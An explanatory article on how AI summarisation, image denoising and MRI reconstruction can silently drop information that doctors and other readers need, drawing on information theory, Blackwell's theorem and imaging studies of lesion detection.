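# When AI preprocessing discards information the downstream human needed

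## How a processing step loses what its reader needed

AI preprocessing automatically alters or condenses a record before a person reads it. Software smooths the grain out of a hospital scan before a radiologist looks for disease. A language model turns the recording of a consultation into a note that the next doctor works from. An official deciding an asylum claim may read a summary of the interview instead of the transcript. These steps are useful because records are long, scans are noisy, and privacy rules restrict who can see some details. But all of these tools can remove something the reader needed and still produce an output that looks complete.

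The source is the original material, such as a scan, recording, transcript or file. A processing step is any automatic operation that turns the source into what someone sees. The reader is the person who decides or acts on the result, and information is decision-relevant if it could change what the reader does. There are often several steps. For example, speech recognition produces a transcript, a language model turns it into a note, and another model condenses years of notes into a page. Each step works from the previous step's output, so later steps can restore a detail lost at the start only by guessing.

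Most steps denoise, summarise, redact or normalise. Denoising estimates what a signal would have looked like without random disturbance. The software is typically trained on pairs of noisy and clean examples, and it suppresses whatever resembles noise, which may include small, faint features that are real. Summarising replaces a long text with a short one, so it has to leave some of it out. Redacting deletes what the reader should not have, usually names, addresses and other details that identify a person. Normalising puts varied material into a standard form by correcting spelling, converting units, or removing "um"s and false starts from speech. Users tend to think of normalising as tidying, so they may not suspect that it deletes anything.

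In every case, somebody decided beforehand what would count as noise, minor detail, identifying information or clutter, usually without knowing what a particular reader would ask.

### Omission and distortion

An omission is information in the source that the reader needed and the output lacks. For example, a patient's file records a penicillin allergy, but the summary doesn't mention allergies. A distortion is output that contradicts the source or adds to it, such as a summary that lists an aspirin allergy when the file records no allergies. Researchers call invented content a hallucination.

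The two failures need different measures. Faithfulness is whether the source supports everything in the output, while coverage is whether a given item in the source appears in the output. For example, a one-sentence summary of a 200-page file can be faithful but cover almost nothing.

Huber (1982), in *Organizational Information Systems*, drew a related distinction between message summarising, which shortens a message while faithfully reproducing its meaning, and message modification, which distorts the meaning, whether by accident or design. A harmful omission fits neither category neatly, since every remaining sentence may be true even though the original meaning is lost. Sometimes an omission also creates a distortion, as when a summary keeps only the first half of "tolerated the drug for two days, then collapsed".

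Omissions are harder to notice than distortions because a checker has to do more to find them. A checker looking for distortion searches the source for support for each sentence of the output, so the output's length limits the number of checks. Finding omissions requires going through the whole source, deciding whether this reader needs each item, and then seeing whether the output includes it, which is the work the processing step was supposed to save. A reader who has only the output cannot do this.

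Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured the difference on answer keys, the lists of acceptable answers used for grading. They planted errors in keys and had language models review them. The models caught wrongly added answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. With false alarms on clean keys subtracted, the detection score was 0.30 for additions and 0.09 for omissions, and the confidence interval for omissions included zero. The researchers confirmed the difference in only one review condition, and an answer key is much tidier than a summary. Still, their explanation carries over to summaries: a wrong addition is on the page for a reviewer to challenge, while finding a missing answer amounts to writing the key again. They also point out that this kind of review can make a key worse, because a reviewer who removes bad entries but overlooks gaps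 shortens the list each time. Similarly, a summarising system that deletes every sentence it cannot support would become more faithful, but its coverage could only stay level or fall.

Language models often miss what has been removed from a document, even when they have the original to compare it with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its elements removed, and asked them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to computer code. Each model received an F1 score, here out of 100, which combines how many of the missing items it found with how many of its answers were right. The best model averaged 71.2, and none scored above 40.0 on code. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on insertions, adding lines from a Harry Potter text to the poems and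 code at the same rate. The three models found nearly all the insertions in the poems and scored at least 86.2 on the code. On average, their scores were 56.9% lower for removals than for insertions.

Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, and the omissions that matter in practice are often single items. When Fu and colleagues put a visible placeholder wherever a line had gone, scores rose by 35.7% on average. They suggest this is because a language model works by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap offers no piece to relate to. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date and the performance gap may have narrowed. The task was also easier in one respect than checking a summary, because the surviving lines were exact copies. An ordinary file-comparison program would have solved it perfectly, but it couldn't check a summary, which rewords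 its source.

The placeholder result also distinguishes redaction from the other three kinds of step. A redacting tool can leave a black bar or a tag such as "[NAME]", which at least shows the reader where to ask about missing information. Denoised images, summaries and normalised transcripts normally show no sign that anything was removed.

### What an average can hide

In a simplified example, a summariser processes 1,000 patient files, each containing 50 items of information, and 100 of the files record a drug allergy. The summariser omits 20 of the allergy entries and keeps everything else, which is far more than any real summariser keeps. Average coverage is 99.96% (49,980 of 50,000 items), and faithfulness is perfect because no summary contains a false sentence. Yet the summaries omit the allergy for one in five of the allergic patients.

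The useful figure is the loss rate among only the files that recorded an allergy, which is 20 out of 100. Spot checks do not easily reveal these losses either. Someone who compares 50 random summaries with their sources should expect to find one bad case, and has more than a one in three chance of finding none.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory sets a limit on what any processing step can do. Call the fact that the reader cares about X (whether this patient is allergic, say), the source Y and the output Z. The mutual information I(X;Y) measures, in bits, how far knowledge of Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is zero when Y has no bearing on X. The arrows in X → Y → Z mean that the output depends on the fact only by way of the source: once Y is fixed, Z has no further connection with X. The data processing inequality then holds:

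If X → Y → Z, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Processing cannot increase the information the source contains about the fact. For example, cleaning a scan cannot add evidence of disease.

The proof is short and worth having, because it also gives the size of the loss. The information that Y and Z together carry about X splits up in two ways:

I(X;Y,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The last term is zero because Z adds nothing about X for someone who already has Y, so I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z). The inequality follows because I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative. This term is also the information lost in processing, which is what someone who has read the output could still learn about X from the source.

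If 10% of patients are allergic and the files record every allergy correctly, the files remove all uncertainty about who is allergic, or 0.47 bits per patient. Summaries that omit a fifth of the allergy entries provide only 0.33 bits per patient. Losing 20% of the mentions therefore loses about 30% of the information, because each lost mention also makes the absence of a mention a less reliable sign that a patient has no allergy.

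The limit still applies to a model trained on millions of other records. Training gives the model knowledge about patients in general that the source lacks, so it can fill a gap with what is typical. That may be a good guess, but everything in the output that is specific to this patient still comes from this patient's source. The step can add patient-specific information only if it consults something else about the same person, such as a pharmacy record, which then becomes part of the source.

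### Blackwell's theorem

Bits are an odd measure of information for a pharmacist. The statistician David Blackwell proved a result in 1951, and generalised it in 1953, that compares sources of information by the quality of the decisions they support.

Blackwell treated a source of evidence as an experiment, described by a table P in which P(y|x) is the probability of observing y when the truth is x. To garble the experiment is to pass each observation through a second table M, where M(z|y) is the probability of turning y into z whatever the truth may be. The reader then faces the table

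Q(z|x) = Σ_y P(y|x) M(z|y), or Q = PM for short.

Any processing step that works from the source alone is a garbling in this sense. Now take a reader with prior beliefs p(x) who chooses the action a with the highest expected utility u(a,x). What the source is worth to this reader is

V(P) = Σ_y max_a Σ_x p(x) P(y|x) u(a,x).

By Blackwell's theorem, V(P) ≥ V(Q) for every p and u if and only if Q is a garbling of P. If Q is a garbling of P, a reader who holds the source could run the garbling privately and act on the result, so having the source can never be worse. Conversely, if Q is not a garbling of P, there is some decision for which a reader would do better with Q.

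Suppose one summariser keeps every allergy and drops vaccination dates, while another does the reverse. Neither summary can be derived from the other, so neither is better for all purposes. A pharmacist would want the summary with the allergies, and a nurse deciding on a tetanus shot would want the one with the dates. A general score for "information kept" can rank the two, but the ranking may not match what either reader needs. This is a reason to use task-based evaluation, which judges a processing step by how well readers perform their task with its output.

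### Silence read as absence

Blackwell assumes the reader knows the table M, and so knows how often the step drops information. Actual readers rarely know this, and the allergy example shows the consequence.

Again 10% of patients are allergic and the summariser drops 20% of the entries. Of 1,000 summaries, 80 mention an allergy. The other 920 do not, and they belong to 900 patients without an allergy and 20 with one. The chance of an allergy, given a summary that does not mention any, is therefore

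0.02 / (0.90 + 0.02) = 0.02 / 0.92 ≈ 2.2%.

This is well below the original 10%, so the summary was somewhat useful. But a reader who assumes that anything the summary doesn't mention is absent will put the chance at zero.

Whether the difference matters depends on the stakes. Suppose that asking a patient about allergies carries a penalty of 1 point and always yields the truth, and that giving the drug to an allergic patient carries a penalty of 100. Switching to another drug carries no penalty for an allergic patient but 10 points for anyone else, because the second drug works less well. With these invented penalties, the results for 1,000 patients are as follows.

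| What the reader has | What the reader does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| The full source | Switches drugs for the 100 allergic patients | 0 |
| The summary, knowing that it drops 20% of entries | Asks the 920 patients whose summaries are silent | 920 |
| No record at all | Asks all 1,000 patients | 1,000 |
| The summary, taking silence as absence | Asks nobody | 2,000 |

The top three rows rank in the order Blackwell's theorem requires. The theorem doesn't cover the bottom row, because that reader is mistaken about what the summary is. That reader ends up worse off than someone with no record. The order can change if the harm and the burden of asking a question are given other values, because asking is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 46 times that burden. A serious drug reaction seems to meet that condition easily.

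The problem is older than computers. March and Simon, in *Organizations* (1958; second edition 1993), a founding text of organisation theory, called it uncertainty absorption. Someone in an organisation draws an inference from a body of evidence and passes on the inference without the evidence. The next person cannot weigh the evidence and has to take the inference on trust, so the original doubts are lost. For example, a clerk who finds no allergies listed in a thin file writes "no known allergies", and the surgeon concludes that the patient has none. When a summary doesn't mention allergies at all, the reader draws the same conclusion without even a clerk's note to base it on.

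### When discarding helps

Herbert Simon also favoured discarding information. In a 1971 essay that Conversable Economist (2015), an economics blog, quotes at length, he argued that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and that most of the cost of information falls on those who receive it. An information system therefore relieves an organisation only if it takes in more than it puts out. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces one of Simon's examples. A foreign office's teletype machines fell behind during busy periods in world affairs, so it replaced them with much faster printers, apparently without considering whether its officials could read any faster.

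None of this contradicts Blackwell, who assumes a reader with unlimited time who makes perfect use of every page. A pharmacist with five minutes and a 200-page file gets only what skimming turns up, and skimming is a garbling too. If skimming finds 60% of the allergy entries and a summary keeps 80%, the summary is better. Skimming does have the advantage that people who skim know they have skipped pages.

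Machines can also gain from discarding information. Engineers routinely clean up images before classifying them, although the data processing inequality implies no benefit from doing so. *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) reports gains from such processing even for image classifiers that would become optimal with enough training examples. A classifier with limited training is somewhat like the pharmacist, unable to extract everything the source contains.

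Simon's fellow panellists in 1971 accepted his argument about attention but had reservations about the remedy. The economist Martin Shubik agreed that the best system is not necessarily the one that processes the most data, and observed that one can swindle small shareholders by overloading them with financial detail. The political scientist Karl Deutsch worried more about what gets thrown out. According to Caulfield, Deutsch wanted organisations to tolerate some redundancy, sending information by several routes so that no single bottleneck could eliminate something relevant. His objection has some force against a summariser that every reader in an institution uses, because they will all miss the same items.

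Discarding is entirely harmless in one case, when what remains is a sufficient statistic for the task. The concept goes back to the statistician Ronald Fisher in 1920. A condensed version T of the source Y is sufficient for X if, for someone who knows T, the rest of Y has no further bearing on X:

P(Y | T, X) = P(Y | T).

The data processing inequality then becomes an equality, I(X;T) = I(X;Y). The standard example is a coin of unknown bias. If the tosses are independent and the bias is constant, the number of heads in 100 tosses is as good as the full sequence for estimating the bias. But the count is not sufficient for someone who suspects that the coin was swapped halfway through, because they need the order of the tosses.

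What a record needs to include also depends on the question, and a record usually has more than one reader. A nurse calculating a dose by body weight may need only the patient's latest weight, but a doctor wondering about cancer needs to see that the patient has lost nine kilograms since spring. A summary that is sufficient for the nurse can therefore be seriously incomplete for the doctor. Designers have methods for choosing what to keep, but all of these methods depend on some account of who will read the output and what for.

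## Noise removal in heart scans

Doctors use myocardial perfusion imaging to see how well blood reaches the heart muscle, usually because they suspect coronary artery disease. The patient receives an injection of a radioactive tracer, which the blood carries into the muscle. A gamma camera moves around the chest in steps and records the photons that the tracer gives off, and software combines these views into a three-dimensional image. This technique is called single-photon emission computed tomography, or SPECT. Patients have one scan under stress and another at rest. Each takes 15 to 20 minutes, and Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPASHT* that this is long enough for patients to become uncomfortable and spoil the image by moving.

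The reader looks for a perfusion defect, a patch in the wall of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) that looks dim because it has taken up less tracer than the muscle around it.

Injecting less tracer exposes the patient to less radiation but gives the camera fewer photons to count. Photon counts fluctuate at random, and the relative fluctuation is inversely proportional to the square root of the count. At a twentieth of the normal dose, it is about 4.5 (√20) times larger, and a dim patch becomes hard to tell from a chance shortage of photons. Denoising software is supposed to turn such a scan into something close to a normal-dose one.

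### A trial with simulated patients

Yu, Rahman and colleagues (2023), in *Need for Objective Task-based Evaluation of Deep Learning-Based Denoising Methods*, tested whether deep-learning denoising software helps anyone find defects. They ran a virtual clinical trial, in which simulated patients pass through a simulated scanner and a program takes the doctor's place. Such a trial is cheap and exposes nobody to radiation. Researchers also know for certain who has a defect, which they seldom do with real patients.

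The team simulated 4,800 patients with varied bodies, hearts and tracer uptake, and gave half of them a defect. The four types of defect covered 90 or 120 degrees of the ventricle's circumference, on its front or lower wall. A physics simulation tracked the photons through the body and into a model of a commercial scanner, producing images at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it.

The denoiser was a convolutional neural network, which builds its output from patterns in small neighbourhoods of the image. Yu and colleagues chose a design that was common in nuclear medicine. During training the network received low-dose images and adjusted itself to bring its output close to the normal-dose images of the same patients. Its training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, was the mean squared error:

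MSE = (1/N) Σ_i (output_i − target_i)²,

where i runs over the N pixels of the image. The team trained 16 networks, one for each combination of defect type and dose, so each network met only the type of defect on which they later tested it. That is an easier job than a hospital would set, although each network had only 200 pairs of images to learn from.

Yu and colleagues then judged the results in two ways. The first was similarity to the normal-dose image, measured with two standard scores. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, so lower is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and equals 1 for identical images.

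The second was detection, which they measured with a numerical observer, a program that scores each image by how strongly it suggests a defect. Scores above a threshold count as positive, and varying the threshold traces the ROC curve. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random image with a defect scores higher than a random image without one.

Their program, a channelised Hotelling observer, first reduces an image to a few numbers, using filters for coarse and fine detail that imitate human vision. It then adds up these numbers, using the weights that best separate the two groups. Earlier studies had found that this type of observer matches human performance on heart scans at about a tenth to an eighth of the normal count, so the 5% dose was below the tested range. The observer had an advantage over a doctor because every image it received was centred on the place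 where the defect was or would have been.

### Similar images, no better detection

Denoising significantly improved both RMSE and SSIM at all four doses and for all four types of defect. The AUC did not change significantly at any dose, and the ROC curves before and after denoising almost overlapped. The paper's abstract describes detection as "often degraded", based on the observer's signal-to-noise ratio, which fell for every type of defect. Given the AUC results, it is safer to conclude that denoising did not improve detection and may have harmed it slightly.

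Denoising can change which patients are diagnosed correctly even when the AUC stays the same. Yu and colleagues show sample images at the 20% dose in which denoising removed a visible defect, and others in which it added a false defect to the image of a healthy heart. Both kinds of image looked smoother and closer to a normal-dose scan than the originals did.

To explain the result, the researchers took apart the observer's signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which determines its AUC. For a single filter the SNR is the difference between the average reading with a defect and the average reading without one, divided by the standard deviation of the readings. For several filters it becomes

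SNR² = Δᵀ K⁻¹ Δ = Σ_m α_m² / λ_m.

Here Δ lists the differences between the two averages, and the matrix K describes how the readings vary, individually and together. The second form breaks this variation into independent directions. α_m is the difference a defect makes along direction m, and λ_m is the variance along that direction.

Denoising reduced the variances λ_m, which should make defects easier to detect. But it also reduced the differences α_m, because images with a defect became more like images without one, and this second effect outweighed the first. In an invented example with one filter, the SNR starts at 1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.76. If denoising cuts the noise by 40% and the contrast of the defect by 50%, the SNR becomes 0.5/0.6, or 0.83, and the AUC falls to 0.72, even though the image looks much cleaner. Yu and colleagues compare the effect to blurring, which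 removes grain but also faint detail.

### Why squared error favours erasing a small defect

A network trained on mean squared error does best, when it is unsure, by producing the average of the possibilities. Suppose that healthy muscle has a brightness of 100 and a defect has a brightness of 80, and that a noisy patch has a 10% chance of being a defect. The expected squared error for each pixel in the patch is then:

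- 360 if the network always draws a defect (0.9 × 20²);
- 40 if it always draws healthy muscle (0.1 × 20²);
- 36 if it draws the average, 98 (0.9 × 2² + 0.1 × 18²).

The best output shows a defect with a tenth of its true contrast, and erasing the defect altogether is nearly as good.

Erasing a small defect adds little to the mean squared error. If the defect covers 25 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, and erasing it produces a squared error of 400 at each of them, the error for that scan rises by 25 × 400 / 10,000 = 1. If one scan in ten has such a defect, the average over all scans rises by 0.1. Halving the standard deviation of the noise from 10 to 5 lowers the error by 75, so a network can score very well while removing every defect.

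A faded defect could still be useful if the patch dimmed in exact proportion to the probability of a defect, because a program could then read the probability off the image. But training does little to ensure this, because getting those 25 pixels right barely improves the score. Fading should also be expected in the 2023 trial, even though half the patients had a defect, because with even odds the best output for an uncertain patch is 90, or half the true contrast.

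If this account is right, small features should be affected most. Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022), in *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, simulated two-dimensional scans at 20% of the normal count, each with or without a bright disc on an irregular background. The discs came in five sizes, from 10 to 30 mm, and four contrasts, from 1.4 to 2 times the background. Across all the discs, denoising lowered RMSE from 0.0562 to 0.0302 and raised SSIM from 0.40 to 0.77, but the AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.66.

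Detection did not improve for any of the 20 combinations. Among the highest-contrast discs, the loss shrank as disc size increased, which fits the arithmetic above. The fall in AUC is much clearer than in the 2023 trial, perhaps because a single network had to process all 20 disc types.

### The ideal observer and deeper networks

A channelised Hotelling observer is a stand-in for a human, so a fall in its AUC could mean only that the image no longer suits that particular program. The ideal observer settles whether the information has gone. For an image g it computes the likelihood ratio

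Λ(g) = p(g | feature present) / p(g | feature absent),

which is how many times more probable the image would be if the feature were there. No other method of scoring achieves a higher AUC. The data processing inequality rules out any gain for the ideal observer from denoising, and if its AUC falls, the image has lost information that no reader can get back.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, approximated the ideal observer with a neural network trained to classify images. Their simulated images were 64 pixels across, with a small faint blob on a lumpy background in half of them. They also tried several weaker observers, including an ordinary Hotelling observer, the best observer that scores an image by a weighted sum of its pixels.

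They were especially interested in the number of layers in the denoising network, because deeper networks tend to do better at whatever they are trained on. The deeper networks did do better by the usual scores. The noisy images had an RMSE of 75.4. A network with 3 layers brought this down to 13.1 and one with 13 layers to 11.5, while SSIM rose from 0.937 to 0.954. But the ideal observer and the Hotelling observer were both worse at detection on denoised images than on noisy ones, and worse still as the denoiser got deeper. This also happened with a second kind of network, whose training loss compared visual features instead of individual pixels, so squared error cannot be the whole explanation.

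Li and colleagues used a simplified network to find where the loss occurred. Because its layers performed only linear operations, they could calculate how well a Hotelling observer would do on the data inside the network as well as on the finished image. The AUC was 0.638 on the noisy images and still 0.638 after the thirteenth layer of a 15-layer network, but it dropped to 0.616 at the last layer. That layer merges 32 intermediate images into one and discarded some of the information the observer needed. The difference is small and the task was hard, but the standard error was only 0.003.

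Li and colleagues also varied the width of the blob. Deeper networks harmed detection of narrow blobs most and made no significant difference for the widest. They again attribute this to squared error, which treats all pixels equally and so gives large features more weight in training.

The results also partly support denoising. The channelised Hotelling observer, which is meant to resemble a person, did somewhat worse on denoised images, but the denoiser's depth made little difference. One weak observer, a shallow neural network, did better on images from a three-layer denoiser than on the noisy originals, though the benefit disappeared when either network was made deeper. This observer probably gained for the same reason as the pharmacist with the 200-page file.

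These three studies tested fairly simple networks on simulated images, and Yu and colleagues drew no conclusions about denoising in general from their trial. They noted that real scans might contain features that help a denoiser, and that a loss function designed for the task might do better.

### What human readers found

Yang and colleagues followed this up with real heart scans from 449 patients, inserting artificial defects into scans that doctors had judged normal. They shortened the scan instead of lowering the dose, keeping 5, 10 or 15 of the original 30 camera views. A network trained on squared error alone still tended to "wash out the defect". It did not improve a channelised Hotelling observer's detection score for men or for women when the two groups were analysed separately.

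The researchers then added a term for detection to the training loss, as *DEMIST* (Rahman, Yu and colleagues, 2024) had done for low-dose scans. With 15 views, the new network had an RMSE of 18.40 and an SSIM of 0.56, compared with 18.43 and 0.57 for the ordinary one. These scores were nearly identical, but detection was significantly better with the new network in five of six comparisons by sex and number of views.

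Four trained readers, none of them physicians, also rated 60 cases with 10 views each. Their AUCs were 0.51 to 0.57 on the unprocessed images, little better than guessing. They reached 0.65 to 0.72 on images from the detection-trained network and 0.72 to 0.85 on the full scans. Processing can therefore help people considerably, though these readers did better still with the views that the short scan left out. The readers did not see the ordinary network's images, so it is unclear how much of their gain came from the detection term.

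The best evidence on experienced doctors comes from computed tomography (CT), which builds images from X-rays. Scanner manufacturers now sell deep-learning reconstruction, which removes noise while turning the X-ray measurements into an image. Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) compared one such product with the older method, iterative reconstruction, in *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*. They scanned 44 cancer patients three times in a single session, at the standard radiation dose and at doses averaging 54% and 36% of it. Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, searched the images for 348 liver lesions of up to 20 mm without knowing the dose or the method.

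Deep learning cut the measured noise by 40% on average but made no significant difference to detection at any dose. At the standard dose, the radiologists found 83.0% of the lesions with either deep learning or the older method. At the lowest dose, they found 58.9% with deep learning and 57.8% with the older method. The software did not hide lesions, but it also did not recover those that the lower dose had obscured.

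| Scan | Noise in the liver (Hounsfield units) | Lesions of 10 mm or less that readers found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, older method | 11.2 | 79.4% |
| Medium dose, deep learning | 8.1 | 54.9% |
| Low dose, deep learning | 8.8 | 45.1% |

Both reduced-dose images were less noisy than the standard-dose image, so a hospital that set its dose by measured noise might well have chosen one of them and missed about half of the small lesions. Two features of the study may exaggerate the drop. The reduced-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the contrast agent had begun to fade from the liver, and the radiologist who compiled the list of true lesions used the standard-dose scans and earlier and later imaging. Neither seems large enough to explain a fall from 79% to 45%. For lesions over 10 mm, the decline was small and not statistically significant.

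Researchers have continued to move towards measuring detection directly. In *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026) set out to judge a deep-learning method by how well small lesions could be detected, using artificial lesions 3 and 5 mm across in test objects.

Results from positron emission tomography (PET) are more favourable. PET also uses a radioactive tracer, often a form of sugar that many tumours absorb strongly, so the reader looks for bright spots instead of dim ones. *Deep learning-enhanced digital-BGO versus TOF PET/CT* compared a scanner that used deep-learning enhancement to another type of scanner. Three readers detected 380 of 450 artificial lesions with the enhanced images and 381 with the other scanner's images. The confidence interval ruled out a loss of more than about five percentage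 points. Because the scanners differed as well as the software, the study shows that the whole system lost few detections, but it does not isolate the effect of the enhancement.

Readers also disagree with their own earlier readings, which can look like a loss due to processing. In *An AI-Based Solution for Denoising Fast-Acquisition [18F]FDG PET*, readers of fast, denoised scans found 68% to 77% of the lesions they had marked on standard scans. When they read the same standard scans a second time, they found 80% of the lesions from the other reading, so most of the apparent loss would have occurred without any change to the images.

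False lesions can be a problem too. Readers in *18F-FDG dose reduction using deep learning-based PET reconstruction* marked a median of two false lesions per patient in one reduced-dose group, and none in the other reduced-dose group or at the standard dose.

Faist, Gnesin and colleagues (2025), in *Lung lesion detectability*, looked at confidence as well as detection. They took PET scans of 49 patients and randomly discarded recorded events to imitate lower doses, down to 1% of the original. Two physicians rated 141 lung lesions on each version, with and without denoising, as negative, probably negative, probably positive or positive. The physicians already knew from CT where the lesions were. Their positive and negative verdicts stayed close to those at full dose down to 30% without denoising and 10% with it. The researchers regard this as a gain, but verdicts on denoised and ordinary images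 at the same dose did not differ significantly.

Denoising had a clearer effect on the physicians' confidence. Readers can tell from visible grain that a scan is poor, and without denoising the share of "probably" ratings rose from 23% at full dose to 43% at the lowest dose, while with denoising it stayed roughly level. At 1% of the dose, the physicians called a third of the lesions positive with or without denoising, compared with two thirds on the original scans. Denoising therefore made them more likely to be certain when they missed a lesion, but no less likely to miss one.

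## Small lesions in MRI scans reconstructed from partial data

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) uses magnetic fields and radio waves, so it avoids the radiation of a heart scan or CT, but it is slow. The scanner records spatial frequencies, which describe how the image varies, from broad shading to sharp edges. It collects these values, called k-space, one line at a time, and a Fourier transform turns the complete set into an image. Hardware limits how quickly the scanner can collect each line, so the main way to shorten a scan is to collect fewer lines. At fourfold acceleration (4×), the scanner collects a quarter of them.

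A plain Fourier transform of the partial data gives an image full of overlapping ghost copies, so software has to estimate what the full scan would have looked like. Some of the missing information comes from the scanner's receiver coils, which pick up the same signal from different positions. The rest comes from what a neural network has learned from other people's full scans. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (2025) describes this as a balance between the acquired data and prior assumptions. With less data, true features are more likely to disappear and false ones are more likely to appear.

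### Unmeasured and erased lesions

Let x be the full image and let A stand for the Fourier transform followed by the deletion of the skipped lines. Leaving noise aside, the scanner's measurements are y = Ax. Because A is linear, a lesion d changes them by exactly Ad:

A(x + d) = Ax + Ad.

If Ad is zero, or too small to detect above the noise, the scanner's data are indistinguishable with and without the lesion, so no software can recover it. Such a lesion is unmeasured. If Ad is clearly above the noise but the reconstruction shows normal tissue, the software has erased the lesion. Only an erased lesion is an omission by the software, because the software never received information about an unmeasured one. A better network could recover an erased lesion, but the hospital has to collect more lines to detect an unmeasured one.

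A radiologist cannot tell from the finished image which has happened, but an experimenter who inserted the feature can, because they can easily calculate Ad. Very small features usually leave some trace in the partial data. A single bright pixel spreads its energy evenly over all spatial frequencies, so sampling a quarter of the lines captures about a quarter of that energy.

### The fastMRI challenges

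New York University and Facebook AI Research released a large collection of raw MRI data and used it to run public contests called the fastMRI challenges. *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (Knoll, Murrell and colleagues, 2020) describes the 2019 contest, which used 1,594 knee scans. The organisers had complete data for every scan and deleted lines of it afterwards, so they could compare each reconstruction with the full image. Teams worked at 4× and 8× acceleration with data from several coils, and at 4× with data combined to imitate a single coil. The organisers thought usable images were feasible at 4×, and included 8× to see how the methods would fail.

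The competition received 33 entries, all based on machine learning. Seven radiologists ranked the four entries with the highest SSIM in each track by overall image quality. At 8× acceleration, five of the seven ranked the same entry first. At 4× acceleration with several coils, three radiologists ranked one entry first and the other four ranked it last.

The report on the contest shows two abnormalities that are visible in the full images but not in any of the four leading reconstructions. One, at 4× acceleration, was an osteophyte, a small bony outgrowth. The other, at 8×, was a tear in the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. Knoll and colleagues did not count how many lesions disappeared overall. They pointed out that any reconstruction method might have lost the osteophyte at 4×, so the contest did not establish whether the networks caused the loss.

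For the 2020 contest, the organisers switched to brain scans and asked six radiologists to rank entries by how well they showed the abnormality. *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction* (Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2020) reports 19 entries from eight groups. The contest again had 4× and 8× tracks. A third track, also at 4×, tested networks on scanners from manufacturers missing from the training data. A neuroradiologist chose six cases for each track, favouring subtle abnormalities at 4× and more obvious ones at 8×. The radiologists compared three finalists per track with images made from the full data.

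At 4× on the familiar scanners, the radiologists sometimes struggled to see any important difference between the finalists. At 8×, several said that none of the images would be acceptable, even though the abnormalities were easier to see. The finalists' average SSIM was 0.959 to 0.964 at 4× and 0.942 to 0.952 at 8×, a small difference that does little to reflect the change in the radiologists' judgments.

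Some networks also turned an abnormality into something that looked like normal anatomy, such as a blood vessel or a sulcus, one of the grooves in the brain's surface. Muckley and colleagues note that images with invented features of this kind had high SSIM scores. SSIM was a much better guide to which finalist radiologists preferred. In 16 of the 18 cases, radiologists gave their best ranking to the finalist with the highest SSIM. But the image ranked best of the three may still be unfit for diagnosis.

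### Searching for features that a network loses

*Addressing The False Negative Problem of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Cheng, Calivá and colleagues, 2020) examines the question that the knee contest left open. The researchers inserted small features into scans and searched for ones that the network failed to reproduce. The figures below come from an extended version of the study, *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models* (Calivá, Cheng and colleagues, 2020).

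The researchers used single-coil knee data from fastMRI. For each test image they generated 11 features, each a random shape of 10 connected pixels at a random position in the central part of the image. They added each feature to the full image, deleted k-space lines as before, and ran the network on the remaining data. They measured the error only on the feature and a five-pixel border around it, and kept the feature with the largest error. If that error exceeded 0.25, a level at which they had seen features vanish, they counted the feature as lost. They consider this threshold conservative because some features may disappear at smaller errors.

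They tested a U-Net, a widely used convolutional network, and I-RIM, which won the single-coil track in 2019. They then retrained both on a mix of ordinary images and images with inserted features, weighting errors at the feature ten times as heavily as the ordinary training loss.

| Network and acceleration | Images with a lost feature, ordinary training | Images with a lost feature, after retraining |
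|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4× | 88.9% | 3.4% |
| U-Net, 8× | 93.0% | 13.4% |
| I-RIM, 4× | 10.6% | 0.01% |
| I-RIM, 8× | 91.0% | 2.9% |

These are worst-case rates, because they count every image in which the network lost at least one of the 11 features. If each feature had the same independent chance of being lost, the U-Net's 88.9% would correspond to about 18% per feature, and I-RIM's 10.6% to about 1%.

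To find out whether the features were missing from the partial data, the researchers compared the data with and without each one. In over 99% of cases the difference exceeded their tolerance for noise, so the data did contain some information about the feature. Features that made a larger difference were reconstructed only slightly more accurately (the correlation between the size of the difference and the reconstruction error was −0.14). Calivá and colleagues conclude that missing data can explain some of the losses but not most of them.

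A trace might still be too faint to use, but the retraining results are more convincing evidence that most traces were usable. The retrained U-Net worked from equally incomplete data and lost a feature in 3.4% of images, compared with 88.9% for the ordinary U-Net. A network can learn from training what such features look like, but it can locate one in a particular knee only from the measurements, so the ordinary network must have been erasing most of the features it lost. Retraining barely changed the usual scores, with the U-Net's SSIM at 4× going from 0.721 to 0.719.

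The benefit hardly carried over to real lesions. A radiologist marked damaged cartilage, bone and menisci in the scans and saw only slight improvement after retraining. The researchers also trained a classifier to recognise lesions in image patches. With patches 64 pixels wide, it detected 78% of the abnormal patches in full images, 70% in U-Net reconstructions at 4× and 60% at 8×. Retraining the U-Net raised its figures to 71% and 62%, but the change was not statistically significant.

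The classifier also raised fewer false alarms on the U-Net's images, and its AUC fell only slightly, from 0.88 on full images to 0.87 at 4× and 0.86 at 8×. Reconstruction seems to have made damaged tissue look more normal without removing most of the evidence. A reader who kept the old threshold would then miss more lesions. But with patches half as wide, the classifier's detection rate did not fall this way.

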